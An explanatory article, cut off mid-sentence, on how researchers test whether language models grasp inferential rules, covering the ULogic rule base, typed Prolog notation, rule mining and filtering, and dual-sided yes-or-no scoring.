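# Testing whether language models grasp inferential rules: entailment probes built from symbolic rule bases, and how to compare models with people

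## What an inferential rule is and what grasping one would mean

An inferential rule is a general statement that if certain facts hold of some things, a further fact holds of them too. For example, if a person is allergic to a substance and a food contains that substance, the person cannot eat the food. People rely on many such rules but seldom state them. Researchers use these rules to test large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge collections of text to predict how a text continues. The researchers write the rules in logical notation, turn each one into yes-or-no questions, and compare the models' answers with people's.

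Researchers test whether models grasp inferential rules because a model may answer everyday questions well and still lack the general rules that connect them. *Can LLMs Reason with Rules?* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking whether Leonardo da Vinci ever drew pictures on a laptop. Models quickly and confidently answer no, which follows from the rule that people have no access to objects created after their death. But models are prone to hesitate and make mistakes on more obscure questions that depend on the same kind of logic, which would be odd if they had used the rule to answer the question about Leonardo. To investigate, Wang and colleagues built ULogic, a collection of 14,647 rules, and tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 models on part of it.

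### The parts of a rule

ULogic's notation comes from Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules. The allergy rule looks like this, with a comment after each percent sign:

```
CanNotEat(Person X, Food Y) :-            % the conclusion
    AllergicTo(Person X, Substance Z),    % first part of the premise
    Contains(Food Y, Substance Z).        % second part of the premise
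```

The sign ":-" means "if". The conclusion is on its left and the premise is on its right, the reverse of the usual English order. The comma between the two parts of the premise means "and". Each part is a fact, which consists of a predicate and the variables it applies to. For example, AllergicTo is a predicate for a relation between a person and a substance. In ULogic, every fact has exactly two variables.

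X, Y and Z are typed variables, that is, placeholders that can stand only for one kind of thing. Person X can be Ana or anyone else, but not a bicycle. (Standard Prolog has no type labels of this sort, and its predicates begin with a small letter, so the rule above is a notation for readers and not code that would run.)

The letters also show which things have to be the same. Z occurs in both facts of the premise, so it must stand for the same substance in both. If Ana is allergic to peanuts and a dish contains soy, each half of the premise is true of some substance, but not of the same one, so the rule does not apply.

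Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define an inferential rule formally in *Beyond Instruction Following*. Let σ be the premise and φ the conclusion. A substitution τ replaces each variable with a particular thing, turning the premise into τ[σ] and the conclusion into τ[φ]. Then "σ, therefore φ" is an inferential rule if, for every substitution τ, the truth of τ[σ] entails the truth of τ[φ]. If the variables are typed, only substitutions that respect the types count.

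For example, if τ replaces X with Ana, Y with satay and Z with peanuts, the premise becomes AllergicTo(Ana, peanuts) and Contains(satay, peanuts). If both are true, CanNotEat(Ana, satay) follows. The rule with these names filled in is an instance of the rule. If Y is plain rice instead, Contains(rice, peanuts) is false, so the premise is false and nothing follows about Ana and rice. She may be able to eat it, or she may have some other reason not to, and both outcomes are consistent with the rule. Only an instance with a true premise and a false conclusion refutes the rule, and one is enough.

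The word "entails" in the definition matters because a bare "if" would be too weak. If a rule only had to avoid ever having a true premise and a false conclusion, then "if a person is 300 years old, that person can eat any food" would pass, since nobody is 300 years old. Logicians call this weak reading material implication. *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) shows that it differs greatly from what people mean when they say one text implies another. Under material implication, the false statement that Oswego is the capital of New York would imply that Austin is the capital of Texas. The premise and conclusion must be connected in some way, and much of the difficulty in this field comes from saying how close the connection must be.

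### Strict rules, default rules and two kinds of entailment

A strict rule has no exceptions. If Town X lies in Region Y and Region Y lies in Region Z, then Town X lies in Region Z, and no further information about the town could change that. A default rule normally holds, but further facts can defeat it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) uses the stock example of a bird named Tweety. Birds usually fly, so on hearing that Tweety is a bird, one may conclude that Tweety flies. On hearing that Tweety is a penguin, one has to withdraw that conclusion, because the more specific information takes precedence.

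Strict reasoning has a property that logicians call monotony, which default reasoning lacks. Monotony means that if a conclusion φ follows from a set of premises Σ, it also follows from Σ together with any further premises Σ′.

Whether a default holds does not depend only on how many instances fit it, so counting them cannot settle the question, although in principle it could for a strict rule. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that "Canadians are right-handed" sounds false even though most Canadians are. "Ducks lay eggs" sounds true, although only some ducks do.

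The allergy rule has the form of a strict rule, but it is much more plausible as a default. "Cannot eat" is loose, since Ana is physically able to eat the satay, just not safely. Some allergies are mild, and some people can tolerate a small amount of the substance, so one person with a mild allergy who eats a peanut without harm is enough to make the strict rule false. Most people would still call the rule correct, and they would be right for everyday purposes.

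The word "entails" is ambiguous. In logic, a premise entails a conclusion if it is impossible for the premise to be true and the conclusion false. Researchers in natural language inference, the study of how computers can recognise what follows from a text, have long used a looser standard. In *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues (2007) count a text as entailing a hypothesis if a person with ordinary background knowledge can infer from the text that the hypothesis is "most likely true". Their guidelines for annotators class very probable but uncertain inferences as "yes".

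Korman and colleagues show that logical entailment can differ in both directions from what ordinary readers infer. "There are Algerians in Paris" entails "There are Algerians in France" for any ordinary reader, but not in logic, because Paris could come to belong to another country. Conversely, a contradiction logically entails every statement, but no reader would draw those inferences. They define entailment by justification, so that a text entails a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically be justified in inferring the hypothesis from it. Entailment in this sense depends on context and is non-monotonic, like default reasoning. It is also not always transitive, so A can entail B and B can entail C without A entailing C.

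Wang and colleagues use both standards. They ask in some questions whether a rule is "very likely to be true" and in others whether the premise "entails" the conclusion. They asked their human participants whether a rule was logically correct with high probability. A respondent who interprets "entails" as a logician would has good grounds for rejecting the allergy rule, while one who thinks of what usually happens will accept it.

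Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested whether 28 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, can tell reasonable inference from deductive inference. They asked whether one can reasonably infer from "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat" that Chuck is cute (yes), whether this follows deductively (no), and whether it follows deductively if all cats are cute (yes). On this simple pattern, the models averaged about 81% correct on the first question, 25% on the second and 75% on the third. Either they took "cats are cute" to mean that every cat is, or they missed the difference between the two kinds of inference, or they leaned towards yes whatever the question. A general leaning towards yes cannot fully explain the results, because the models rejected the default conclusion 87% of the time when the premises stated outright that the individual was an exception. Those cases were fairly easy, however, since the premises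 contradicted the conclusion word for word. These are also old models, and even among them the best, Claude 3 Opus, scored above 96% on the 15 least disputed patterns of default reasoning.

### Judging a rule, applying a rule and finding a rule

"Understanding a rule" can mean at least three different abilities, and a model could have one of them without the others.

To judge a rule, a model must decide whether the conclusion follows from the premise. It receives the whole rule, with variables rather than particular people or things. Wang and colleagues test this with ULogic, using a method called entailment probing. They ask the model whether the premise entails the conclusion in order to find out whether it grasps the rule that links them.

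Applying a rule means taking it as given and drawing the right conclusion about a particular case. Sun and colleagues test this with their benchmark RuleBench and split the task into two steps. The model must first trigger the rule by noticing that it fits the case and matching the people and things in the question to the rule's variables. Then it must execute the rule by drawing the conclusion. A model can fail at the matching even if it would have drawn the conclusion correctly, especially when the prompt contains other rules that are true but irrelevant.

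Judging a rule and applying it can lead to very different answers. Sun and colleagues illustrate their own definition with the rule that if one person likes another, the other likes them back. This is plainly false of people, so a model asked to judge the rule should reject it. But a model that has to follow the rule, and is told that Mike likes Jane, should answer that Jane likes Mike. Conversely, a model may agree with the allergy rule when somebody states it and still put satay on the menu when Ana comes to dinner, because planning a menu requires it to recall the rule unprompted.

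Finding a rule means working it out from examples. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave models a task that psychologists had earlier used with people. The learner sees small sets of objects that differ in size, colour and shape, guesses which are "wudsy", and then gets the correct labels. The hidden rule may be simple (an object is wudsy if it is blue) or complicated (it is wudsy if it is blue or small but not both, or if it is the only medium-sized object in its set). Across four experiments, language models matched the pattern of human answers at least as well as the best earlier computational models of the task, which have logical concepts built in. This is good evidence about learning from examples, but it doesn't show how the same models would judge a finished rule about allergies, where there are no labels to learn from and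 the answer depends on some knowledge of food and bodies.

### Performance and competence

Even for judging alone, a test score is not the same as a grasp of the rule. In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's knowledge of a language (competence) from the speaker's use of it on particular occasions (performance). Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, apply this distinction to reasoning and base a testing method on it. For them, a claim of competence covers the whole family of problems that one rule governs, including larger problems and rewordings of the same problem, while performance is what a model does on the particular items chosen for a test.

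By definition, an inferential rule covers every substitution. The possible combinations of people, foods and substances are endless, as are the ways of phrasing the rule, so a test can only sample them. Wrong answers can therefore show that a model does not apply a rule reliably, but no number of right answers can show that it always will. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that AI researchers mostly report the score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with accepted answers, as if it were the ability itself.

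A model can also answer correctly without using the rule. "Allergic", "contains" and "cannot eat" appear together in many texts about food, and a model could say yes because of that association, without registering how the variables link the facts. Changing one letter would expose this. If Person X is allergic to Substance Z and Food Y contains Substance W, the vocabulary is the same but the conclusion no longer follows. A model may also repeat something from its training data, such as that people with peanut allergies should avoid satay. Keeping the variables in place rules out recall of that particular fact but not of the general one, since "people cannot eat foods that contain what they are allergic to" could also have appeared in its training data.

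Benchmark scores do seem to be mixtures of this kind. The experiments in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) suggest that they reflect memorised questions and answers, statistical generalisation between training examples, and reliance on surface patterns. Jiang and Zhai cite a 2025 result in which GPT-3.5 scored higher on two well-known tests of logical reasoning when the prompt told it to avoid logical reasoning, so those tests were not measuring only logic.

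A language model can also fail a test of an ability it has, just as an anxious student can fail an exam on material she knows. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of treating every failure as proof that the ability is missing. The failure may come from some extra demand of the test. For instance, asking a model to say whether a sentence is grammatical requires more than the knowledge of grammar that the question is meant to measure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that cannot answer in the format a test requires but may still show its competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible completions.

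This is compatible with Jiang and Zhai's approach because their condition concerns behaviour, not hidden knowledge. A model meets the condition if it answers correctly across the sizes and wordings of a problem, and a failure violates it whatever the reason. They say that such a failure does not reveal its internal cause. So if a model accepts the allergy rule in one wording and rejects it in another, it has not applied the rule reliably, which is what somebody who depends on its answers needs to know. Further tests are needed to tell whether the problem is its grasp of the rule or its reading of the question, and they must hold one of the two fixed.

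## Building a rule base from typed symbolic rules

To test how well models judge rules, researchers need thousands of rules that people agree are correct, covering many subjects. They can have a language model write the rules, extract them from text or databases with a program, or write them by hand. For ULogic, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write candidate rules, then removed the bad ones using simple programs, GPT-4 and finally paid human annotators. Their running example, the allergy rule, shows what happens at each step.

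### From kinds of things to candidate rules

Wang and colleagues began with primitive rules, which are about general kinds of things and do not break down into simpler rules. To find the kinds, they collected the most common end points of "is a" links in ConceptNet, a large graph of everyday knowledge. The link from "apple" to "fruit", for example, ends at "fruit". When a term was too specific, they looked for a more general one in ConceptNet or in WordNet, a database of English words and their relations. This gave them 32 kinds, including Person, Food, Substance, Disease, Vehicle, Tool, Region, Job and Legislation. They got 18 common properties from GPT-4, including Age, Price, Temperature and Speed.

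Properties can also be the types of variables. A rule about driving, for instance, compares two ages:

```
CanDrive(Person X, Vehicle Y) :-
    Have(Person X, Age Z1),                % the person's age
    RequireMinimumAge(Vehicle Y, Age Z2),  % the minimum age for the vehicle
    BiggerThan(Age Z1, Age Z2).            % the comparison
```

Wang and colleagues next produced the conclusions of the rules. They paired every kind with itself and with every other kind, which makes 528 pairs if order does not matter. They then asked GPT-4 for predicates, five at a time, that could link the two members of a pair, such as CanEat for Person and Food. The predicates covered five domains: what a person can do with an object (affordance), whether one thing can get at another (accessibility), how two things interact, where something is, and what a person needs to do. In the first three domains they also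 negated each predicate, so CanEat(Person X, Food Y) gave them CanNotEat(Person X, Food Y), the conclusion of the allergy rule, which did not yet have a premise.

Going through all the pairs covers combinations that GPT-4 might not produce if simply asked for rules of everyday life. But some of the combinations are strange. For example, Wang and colleagues list the conclusion that an animal can access a tool, and it is hard to say what would make that true.

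GPT-4 then wrote premises for each conclusion, some with one fact and some with several. For CanNotEat(Person X, Food Y), a suitable premise is that the person is allergic to Substance Z and the food contains it. The prompt contained two worked examples and asked for every rule in both Prolog notation and English, so that a program can later check the symbolic form and a person can read the sentence.

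Wang and colleagues also used logit bias, a setting that makes chosen words more likely to appear in a model's output. They applied it to the names of the kinds and properties so that GPT-4 would write general rules about substances rather than, for example, a rule about peanuts.

### Checking the form of a rule

Simple programs then removed candidates that had the wrong form. The most interesting of these checks treats the premise as a small graph. Each variable is a point, and each fact is a line between its two variables. A rule passes only if there is a path from X to Y. Here is the allergy rule next to the broken version mentioned earlier, in which the food contains Substance W instead of Substance Z:

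```
Passes:   X ---AllergicTo--- Z ---Contains--- Y

Fails:    X ---AllergicTo--- Z       W ---Contains--- Y
```

Every food contains some substance, so under the broken rule a person with any allergy could not eat anything. The same problem arises whenever the path is broken, because the premise then sets one condition for X and a separate condition for Y, and the conclusion would have to hold for every X and Y that meet them, even if X and Y are unrelated.

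Programs that mine rules from databases use similar conditions. Ławrynowicz, Galárraga and colleagues (2024), in *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining*, call a rule connected if you can get from any fact in it to any other through shared variables. If the conclusion counts as one of the facts, the broken allergy rule is connected, because CanNotEat(Person X, Food Y) joins the two halves. ULogic's check is stricter because it looks only at the premise. Ławrynowicz and colleagues also call a rule closed if every variable occurs in at least two facts. The broken rule is not closed, because Z and W each occur in only one.

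They also call a rule safe if all the variables in its conclusion occur in its premise. In their example of an unsafe rule, the premise gives a person's nationality and the official language of that country, and the conclusion says that the person speaks y, a variable that isn't in the premise. At best, this tells us that the person speaks some language. ULogic's check also rules out such cases, since no path can reach a variable that is missing from the premise.

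The check rejects some good rules and accepts some that make no sense. A person who has died of a disease cannot eat any food, so DiedOf(Person X, Disease Z) is a good premise for CanNotEat(Person X, Food Y), but the check would reject this rule because the premise does not mention Y. Wang and colleagues give an example of a senseless rule with an unbroken path: if a plant blooms in the season of a person's birth, the person can access the plant. The path runs from the person through the season to the plant, just as it runs from the person through the substance to the food in the allergy rule. The check tests only whether the facts share variables in the right way, not whether they are relevant to the conclusion.

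Other checks removed rules that had types not on the lists, more than three facts in the premise, or a negative word in both the premise and the conclusion. Wang and colleagues considered this last group trivial. One example is the rule that a person cannot eat a food if they cannot access it.

The limits on types and length are only a rough test of whether a rule is primitive. One could split even the allergy rule into two simpler rules: if a person is allergic to something in a food, the food is harmful to that person, and if a food is harmful to a person, the person cannot eat it. Whether a rule can be split this way depends on which predicates are available, so "primitive" in ULogic mostly means short and general.

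About 78% of the candidates passed the checks on form.

### GPT-4 as a critic of its own rules

Wang and colleagues next showed GPT-4 the English version of each remaining rule and asked it to judge whether the rule was accurate and explain its answer. The prompt included one correct and one incorrect rule as examples, to avoid biasing GPT-4 towards one answer. In one of these prompts, the incorrect example was the rule about seasons and plants. GPT-4 accepted about 80% of the rules it was shown, which left 62% of the original candidates.

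People checked a sample of 100 rules from before GPT-4 filtered them and found that only 42 were valid. GPT-4 kept 79 of the 100, including 40 of the valid ones, so the share of valid rules rose from 42% to 51%.

GPT-4 was right in 19 of the 21 cases where it rejected a rule, but it rejected far too few. It accepted 39 of the 58 invalid rules in the sample, or about two thirds. The sample is small, but the result is clear enough to show that GPT-4 could not have produced a trustworthy rule base without human help, and that writing plausible rules is a very different ability from recognising bad ones.

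These figures are for GPT-4, and later models may do better. In *Commonsense on Demand*, Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr (2025) asked two open models to write commonsense knowledge that would help decide whether one sentence follows from another, such as that a person who has been shot would typically show signs of injury or distress, not a big grin. On two well-known sets of sentence pairs, 64% and 57% of the statements by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b counted as correct, compared with 44% and 38% for Meta's older Llama-3.1-70B.

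These percentages are not directly comparable with the 42% for GPT-4. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated how helpful each statement was from 1 to 10. Only ratings of 9 or 10 counted as correct, so a true but unhelpful statement could count as wrong. The statements were also about particular pairs of sentences and had no typed variables. Still, the gap between the two models suggests that the share of good rules depends heavily on which model writes them.

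### New predicates and human checks

GPT-4 tends to repeat itself, so Wang and colleagues varied the predicates before the final check, using extra rules with a single fact in the premise. GPT-4 had written and filtered these rules in the same way.

In the allergy rule, backward chaining could replace Contains(Food Y, Substance Z) in the premise with HasIngredient(Food Y, Substance Z), using an extra rule that a food contains any substance it has as an ingredient. The conclusion would still follow. Forward chaining could instead change the conclusion to ShouldAvoid(Person X, Food Y), using an extra rule that a person should avoid any food they cannot eat. Each original rule yielded one new rule of each type. If an extra rule is wrong, the new rule may be wrong too, so this step can add errors as well as variety. Wang and colleagues then removed rules that were too repetitive.

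Finally, Wang and colleagues recruited annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Applicants had to live in one of five English-speaking countries and answer three test cases correctly. Three annotators judged whether each rule's premise and conclusion were clear and whether the conclusion followed. A rule stayed in the rule base only if all three approved it.

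The requirement that all three annotators agree gives up some good rules to get rid of many bad ones. Suppose that each annotator accepts 90% of good rules and 20% of bad ones, and makes mistakes independently. If two votes out of three were enough, 97% of the good rules would survive, but so would about 10% of the bad ones. If all three have to agree, only 73% of the good rules survive, but less than 1% of the bad ones do. In practice, people often make the same mistakes, so more bad rules will get through than this calculation suggests.

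The table gives the share of rules that the annotators accepted in each domain, with the number of rules in the finished collection.

| Domain | Example of a conclusion | Accepted by annotators | Primitive rules | Compositional rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordance | A person can drive a vehicle | 48% | 1,132 | 750 |
| Accessibility | A person can access a show | 37% | 1,741 | 2,500 |
| Interaction | One substance can submerge in another | 53% | 4,253 | 2,576 |
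| Location | A food originated from a region | 54% | 525 | 428 |
| Person's need | A person needs to water a plant | 49% | 316 | 426 |
| Total | | | 7,967 | 6,680 |

Accessibility did worst, perhaps because "access" is vague. In one of the published rules, a person who is allergic to a material cannot access a tool made of it. This rule replaces the food in the allergy rule with a tool, but it is much less convincing because the person could wear gloves.

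Wang and colleagues built the longer, compositional rules by replacing facts in a rule's premise with other facts that imply them. These bring ULogic's total to 14,647 rules, and nobody checked them individually. GPT-4 wrote 2,559 of the primitive rules as links for building these longer ones. More than half of the primitive rules are about interactions and only 4% are about people's needs, so an average over the whole collection would mostly reflect interactions.

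To test language models, Wang and colleagues selected 1,104 rules and checked them themselves. Their check matters because, as they acknowledge, the full collection may still contain errors after the human check. GPT-4 had already helped choose the rules and human annotators had agreed on them, which also affects what the tests can show about models and people.

### Mining rules from text

Researchers can also look for rules in what people have written instead of asking a model for them. In *SherLIiC*, Schmitt and Schütze (2019) extracted typed rules from a version of ClueWeb09, a large collection of web pages, in which names are linked to entries in Freebase, a database of people, places, organisations and other named things. Freebase assigns most entries one or more types, which play the same role as Person and Food in ULogic.

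The types help with words that have several meanings. A person who runs a company leads it, but a computer that runs software executes it and does not lead it. A rule from "run" to "lead" is therefore right for some types and wrong for others.

Schmitt and Schütze first collected the relations that web pages express between pairs of named things, such as one country annexing another. To find candidate rules, they looked for relations that hold of the same pairs unusually often. Let A be the set of pairs that stand in the premise relation and B the set of pairs that stand in the conclusion relation. Their main score is

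```
Relv(A, B) = P(B | A) / P(B)
```

The score is the probability that a pair is in B if it is in A, divided by the probability that any given pair is in B. Suppose that 50 pairs are in A, 100 are in B, 10 are in both, and there are 10 million possible pairs. Then P(B | A) is 10/50, or 0.2, and P(B) is 100/10,000,000, or 0.00001. The score is 20,000, above the minimum of 1,000 that Schmitt and Schütze required.

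A few famous names could distort this score, so they also measured how varied the shared pairs were. They divided the number of different things in those pairs by twice the number of pairs, and required at least 0.6. If ten shared pairs each match the United States with a different country, they contain 11 different things, which gives 11/20, or 0.55, and the candidate fails. They used a further score to test whether the overlap was statistically significant.

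This procedure produced about 960,000 candidates. Schmitt and Schütze took a random sample of 5,267 and asked people on Mechanical Turk whether the conclusion was certain to be true, given the premise. They left out candidates that people found incomprehensible, for example because a program had misread the grammar of a sentence. In the end, 3,985 candidates had labels from at least five annotators each, and by majority vote only 33% of these were valid rules.

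Many of the others show the errors a program makes when it relies on words that occur with the same names. Countries that win wars against each other have often declared war on each other too, but winning a war does not imply that a declaration is happening at the same time. Likewise, "is fighting with" does not imply "is allied with", although both relations often link the same countries.

Schmitt and Schütze wanted such cases in their collection because wrong rules that look right help make a test difficult. They point out that an earlier collection with stricter filters would be a poor test, because a system that always answered yes would score close to 100%. The 33% is therefore not a sign that their method failed, but it does mean that nobody should treat the unlabelled candidates as correct rules.

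The annotators all agreed on 53% of the candidates. Disagreement was much more common when the majority thought the rule was valid. If Schmitt and Schütze had required all annotators to agree, as Wang and colleagues did, they would have lost a large share of their valid rules.

Mined types can also be odd. One valid rule in SherLIiC is that if A is president of B, A is representing B. The type of A in this rule is "book author", presumably because many presidents have written books. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their types in advance, but this limited them to a few dozen.

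Programs can also mine rules directly from a knowledge graph, a database of facts such as who was born where. Ławrynowicz and colleagues give the example that if a person's country of birth has an official language, the person speaks that language. The program counts how often the premise is true and how often the conclusion is true as well. But such databases are incomplete. In one of the paper's examples, a rule predicts that three people speak English, and the database confirms this for two but lists no languages for the third, Angela Merkel. The rule is right in two cases out of three if a missing fact counts as false, but in two out of two if the program ignores people whose languages are unknown.

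AMIE, a well-known program of this kind, uses the second method, but only 30% to 40% of the predictions from its rules were correct on one large database. By default, it looks only for rules with up to three facts, because the number of possible rules grows very quickly with length.

More recent work uses language models to extract rules from documents. In *RuleWeaver*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 11,145 simple if-then rules from government reports, how-to guides, contracts and book summaries. They removed rules that were unclear, combined several conditions or depended on outside knowledge. After grouping similar rules and inspecting them by hand, they kept 200, less than 2% of the original set. Many of the discarded rules were probably repetitive, so the share discarded is not an error rate. They then added exceptions and conflicts to the remaining rules in several rounds to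 make them more like real policies, such as a refund policy that excludes opened items unless they are defective.

### Writing rules by hand

People can also write the rules and use a language model only for the facts. SmartyPat, a system that generates examples of bad reasoning, works this way. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Socrates or Smartypants*, first collected 502 posts with faulty logic from a humorous Reddit forum. They estimate that selecting, labelling and rewriting these took one person about 63 hours. Just three types of fallacy made up about 80% of the labels.

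To get more examples of the rare types, they wrote Prolog rules for 11 kinds of fallacy. The fallacy of composition, for example, consists in assuming that a whole has a property because one of its parts does. In simplified form, the rule is:

```
composition_fallacy(Part, Property, Whole) :-
    has_property(Part, Property),
    is_part_of(Part, Whole),
    lacks_property(Whole, Property).
```

A chimney is part of a building and can survive a fire, but the building as a whole cannot. These three facts fit the rule, so Prolog returns them as an example of the fallacy. Claude 3.7 wrote new facts in the same format, Prolog selected the combinations that fit the rule, and Claude turned them into sentences. A person wrote the rule here, whereas in ULogic a language model wrote the rules.

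Xu and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods. In one, the model wrote fallacies directly. In the other, it wrote its own Prolog rules as well as the facts. GPT-4o then rated how well 20 sentences of each type matched the intended fallacy, from 0 to 3. Average scores ranged from 1.8 to 2.6 for direct writing, from 1.9 to 2.6 with the model's own Prolog, and from 2.8 to 3.0 with the handwritten rules. Using Prolog alone helped only a little, and most of the improvement came from having people write the rules.

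Prolog can guarantee that the facts fit the pattern, but not that they are true. If the model writes that a building lacks a property it has, Prolog will still return the example, and the sentence will have the wrong label. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that all their labels are correct.

### Coverage, correctness and cost

Handwritten rules are easy to control but often narrow in scope. Wang and colleagues mention one handwritten collection that deals only with family relationships. They also criticise rules from a crowdsourced collection as too simple and specific, such as the rule that if X runs out of steam, X becomes tired. Writing rules by hand can still make sense when a few general rules can produce many test items, as in SmartyPat and LINK, two datasets that started from handwritten rules.

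Mining can find rules that nobody thought to write down. Schmitt and Schütze found that six older collections together contained only about half of the valid rules in SherLIiC. But every rule in SherLIiC has only one fact in its premise, and the relations are mostly between named people, organisations and places. The allergy rule has two facts in its premise and is about food and substances, so this method would not have found it. ULogic has longer premises and covers more everyday subjects, but it can only contain rules that GPT-4 could generate.

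Human checking costs more per valid rule when more of the candidates are bad. Wang and colleagues paid an average of 12 cents per judgement, with three judgements per candidate. If all 7,967 primitive rules went through the human check, the acceptance rates imply about 16,700 candidates and a total cost of around $6,000, or about 75 cents and roughly six judgements for each rule they kept. Schmitt and Schütze needed about 15 judgements for each valid rule because they used more annotators and fewer of their candidates were valid, but they also got labelled examples of wrong rules.

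Researchers can avoid this problem altogether by making up rules that do not have to be true of the real world. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduced RuleWorld, which has 4.94 million rules that do not contradict one another. The rules are deliberately unrealistic, so that a model cannot rely on what it learned in training. For example, one rule is that anything entering a forest catches fire.

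Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, went further and used meaningless predicates, such as p and q. Their program generates random sets of rules and facts, and the task is to decide whether a given statement follows from them. A Prolog interpreter confirms the right answer in half a second even for the largest problems, and no annotator has to decide whether a rule is reasonable.

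Such collections are good for testing whether a model can apply rules, but not whether it can judge them. Testing judgment requires rules like the one about allergies, and someone has to decide whether those rules are correct.

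## Turning a rule into questions and scoring the answers

A model that answers yes to every question will accept the allergy rule, so a single yes-or-no question shows little about whether it grasps the rule. The answer might also change if the question were worded slightly differently. To address both problems, Wang and colleagues asked about each rule ten times, using five wordings for the rule itself and the same five for a version with the opposite conclusion.

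### Five wordings and two worked examples

| What the question asks | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Is the rule "very likely to be true"? | True or False |
| Is the rule "valid and correct"? | Right or Wrong |
| Does the premise entail the conclusion? | Yes or No |
| The same, with the premise and the conclusion set out separately | Yes or No |
| Given the observations, can we draw the conclusion? | Yes or No |

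Wang and colleagues averaged the scores over the five wordings and also reported how much they varied. A model can average 80% by judging the same 80% of the rules correctly in every wording, or by judging every rule correctly in four wordings and wrongly in the fifth. If a rule counted only when all five answers were right, the score would be 80% in the first case and 0% in the second. LINK used this stricter scoring and required correct answers in all 13 of its wordings.

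Different answers to different wordings are not always a sign of confusion, because some wordings ask what is likely and others what is entailed.

All five of ULogic's wordings put the positive answer first: true before false, right before wrong, yes before no. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that a model may often say yes because it agrees with the statements, favours the word "yes" or favours whichever option comes first. In 1.35 million trials with ten frontier models and twenty moral dilemmas, the largest apparent biases had almost nothing to do with the models' verdicts on the statements. ULogic's questions vary the words but not the order, so they cannot distinguish a tendency to agree from a tendency to choose the first option.

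Before each question, the prompt shows two worked examples, one with a correct rule and one with an incorrect rule, because a model shown two correct rules might copy the pattern and answer "true" again. But worked examples do not always help. In *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models*, Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025) asked 24 models simple logical questions about triangles and squares. Adding six examples, three answered yes and three answered no, lowered performance overall.

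### Explanations that come after the answer

ULogic's prompt asks the model to answer "and also explain why". Wang and colleagues call this chain-of-thought prompting, but that term usually means that the model reasons first and answers afterwards. The order matters because a language model writes its output from left to right, in small pieces of text called tokens, and each token depends only on the text before it. In simplified form:

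```
answer       depends on:  question + instruction
explanation  depends on:  question + instruction + answer
```

An explanation written after the answer therefore cannot have helped to produce it. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested this directly in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* by giving models examples of solved maths problems. When the examples gave the reasoning before the answer, the largest models solved more than twice as many problems on the hardest test as they did when the examples gave no reasoning. When the reasoning came after the answer, they did about as well as with no reasoning.

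ULogic's explanations could not change the answers, but its request for them may have changed some, because the model reads the request before answering. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told models to state the answer immediately and then justify it. Compared with asking for the answer alone, this improved accuracy in about 85% of 117 model-benchmark pairs. The gains were large on competition mathematics but averaged only about 3% on a set of multi-step reasoning tasks. Raganato and colleagues also found that asking for a reason after the answer tended to help, but the effect was not statistically significant.

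Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4, a 2023 model, write one sentence of reasoning before answering, and it did worse. We can infer little from this about models that write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. ULogic's main scores measure how well a model judges a rule without writing out any reasoning first.

### Credit only for two right answers

The twin of the allergy rule has the same premise but says that the person can eat the food. In dual-sided probing, a model gets credit for a rule only if it accepts the rule and rejects the twin. There are four possible pairs of answers:

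| "Cannot eat the food" | "Can eat the food" | Credit | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 1 | The model grasps the rule |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | It leans towards yes |
| No | No | 0 | It leans towards no, or thinks neither conclusion follows |
| No | Yes | 0 | It has the rule backwards |

A model that always answers "true" gets every rule right and every twin wrong, so its ordinary accuracy is 50% but its dual-sided score is 0. A model that always answers "false" gets the same two scores.

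A model that answers each question independently at random, with yes and no equally likely, has a 50% chance of accepting the rule and a 50% chance of rejecting the twin, so its expected score is 25%. More generally, if it answers yes with probability p, its expected score is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0.5 and falls to 9% when p is 0.9.

A baseline of 50% is also sensible. A model that understands that "can eat" and "cannot eat" are opposites, but knows nothing about allergies, could accept one conclusion at random and reject the other, which would score 50%. A score of 45% is therefore better than the 25% expected from independent coin tosses, but it does not show any knowledge of the rules.

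Now suppose a model is right about 90% of the rules and 90% of the twins. Out of 100 rules, it makes ten mistakes on each side. If the mistakes concern the same ten rules, it gets both answers right for the other 90. If they concern twenty different rules, it gets both right for only 80. If mistakes on the two sides are independent, the expected score is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. In general, if A is the accuracy on the rules and B the accuracy on the twins, then

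```
max(0, A + B − 1)  ≤  dual-sided score  ≤  min(A, B)
```

Jiang and Zhai prove that every value in this range is possible, so the two accuracies alone don't determine the dual-sided score. Comparing such a score with ordinary accuracy from another test is misleading, because a model with a dual-sided score of 80% may answer 90% of the individual questions correctly.

The scores in ULogic's charts also have a margin of error, since each is based on 150 randomly chosen rules. If a model's true score is 80%, about 95% of such samples would give a score within 6 points of it. Differences of less than 6 points between two models may be due to chance.

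### Can a rule and its twin both be true?

Wang and colleagues justify their scoring with the law of non-contradiction, which says that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They infer that "if P, then C" and "if P, then not C" cannot both be true either. This does not follow under material implication, the weak reading of "if":

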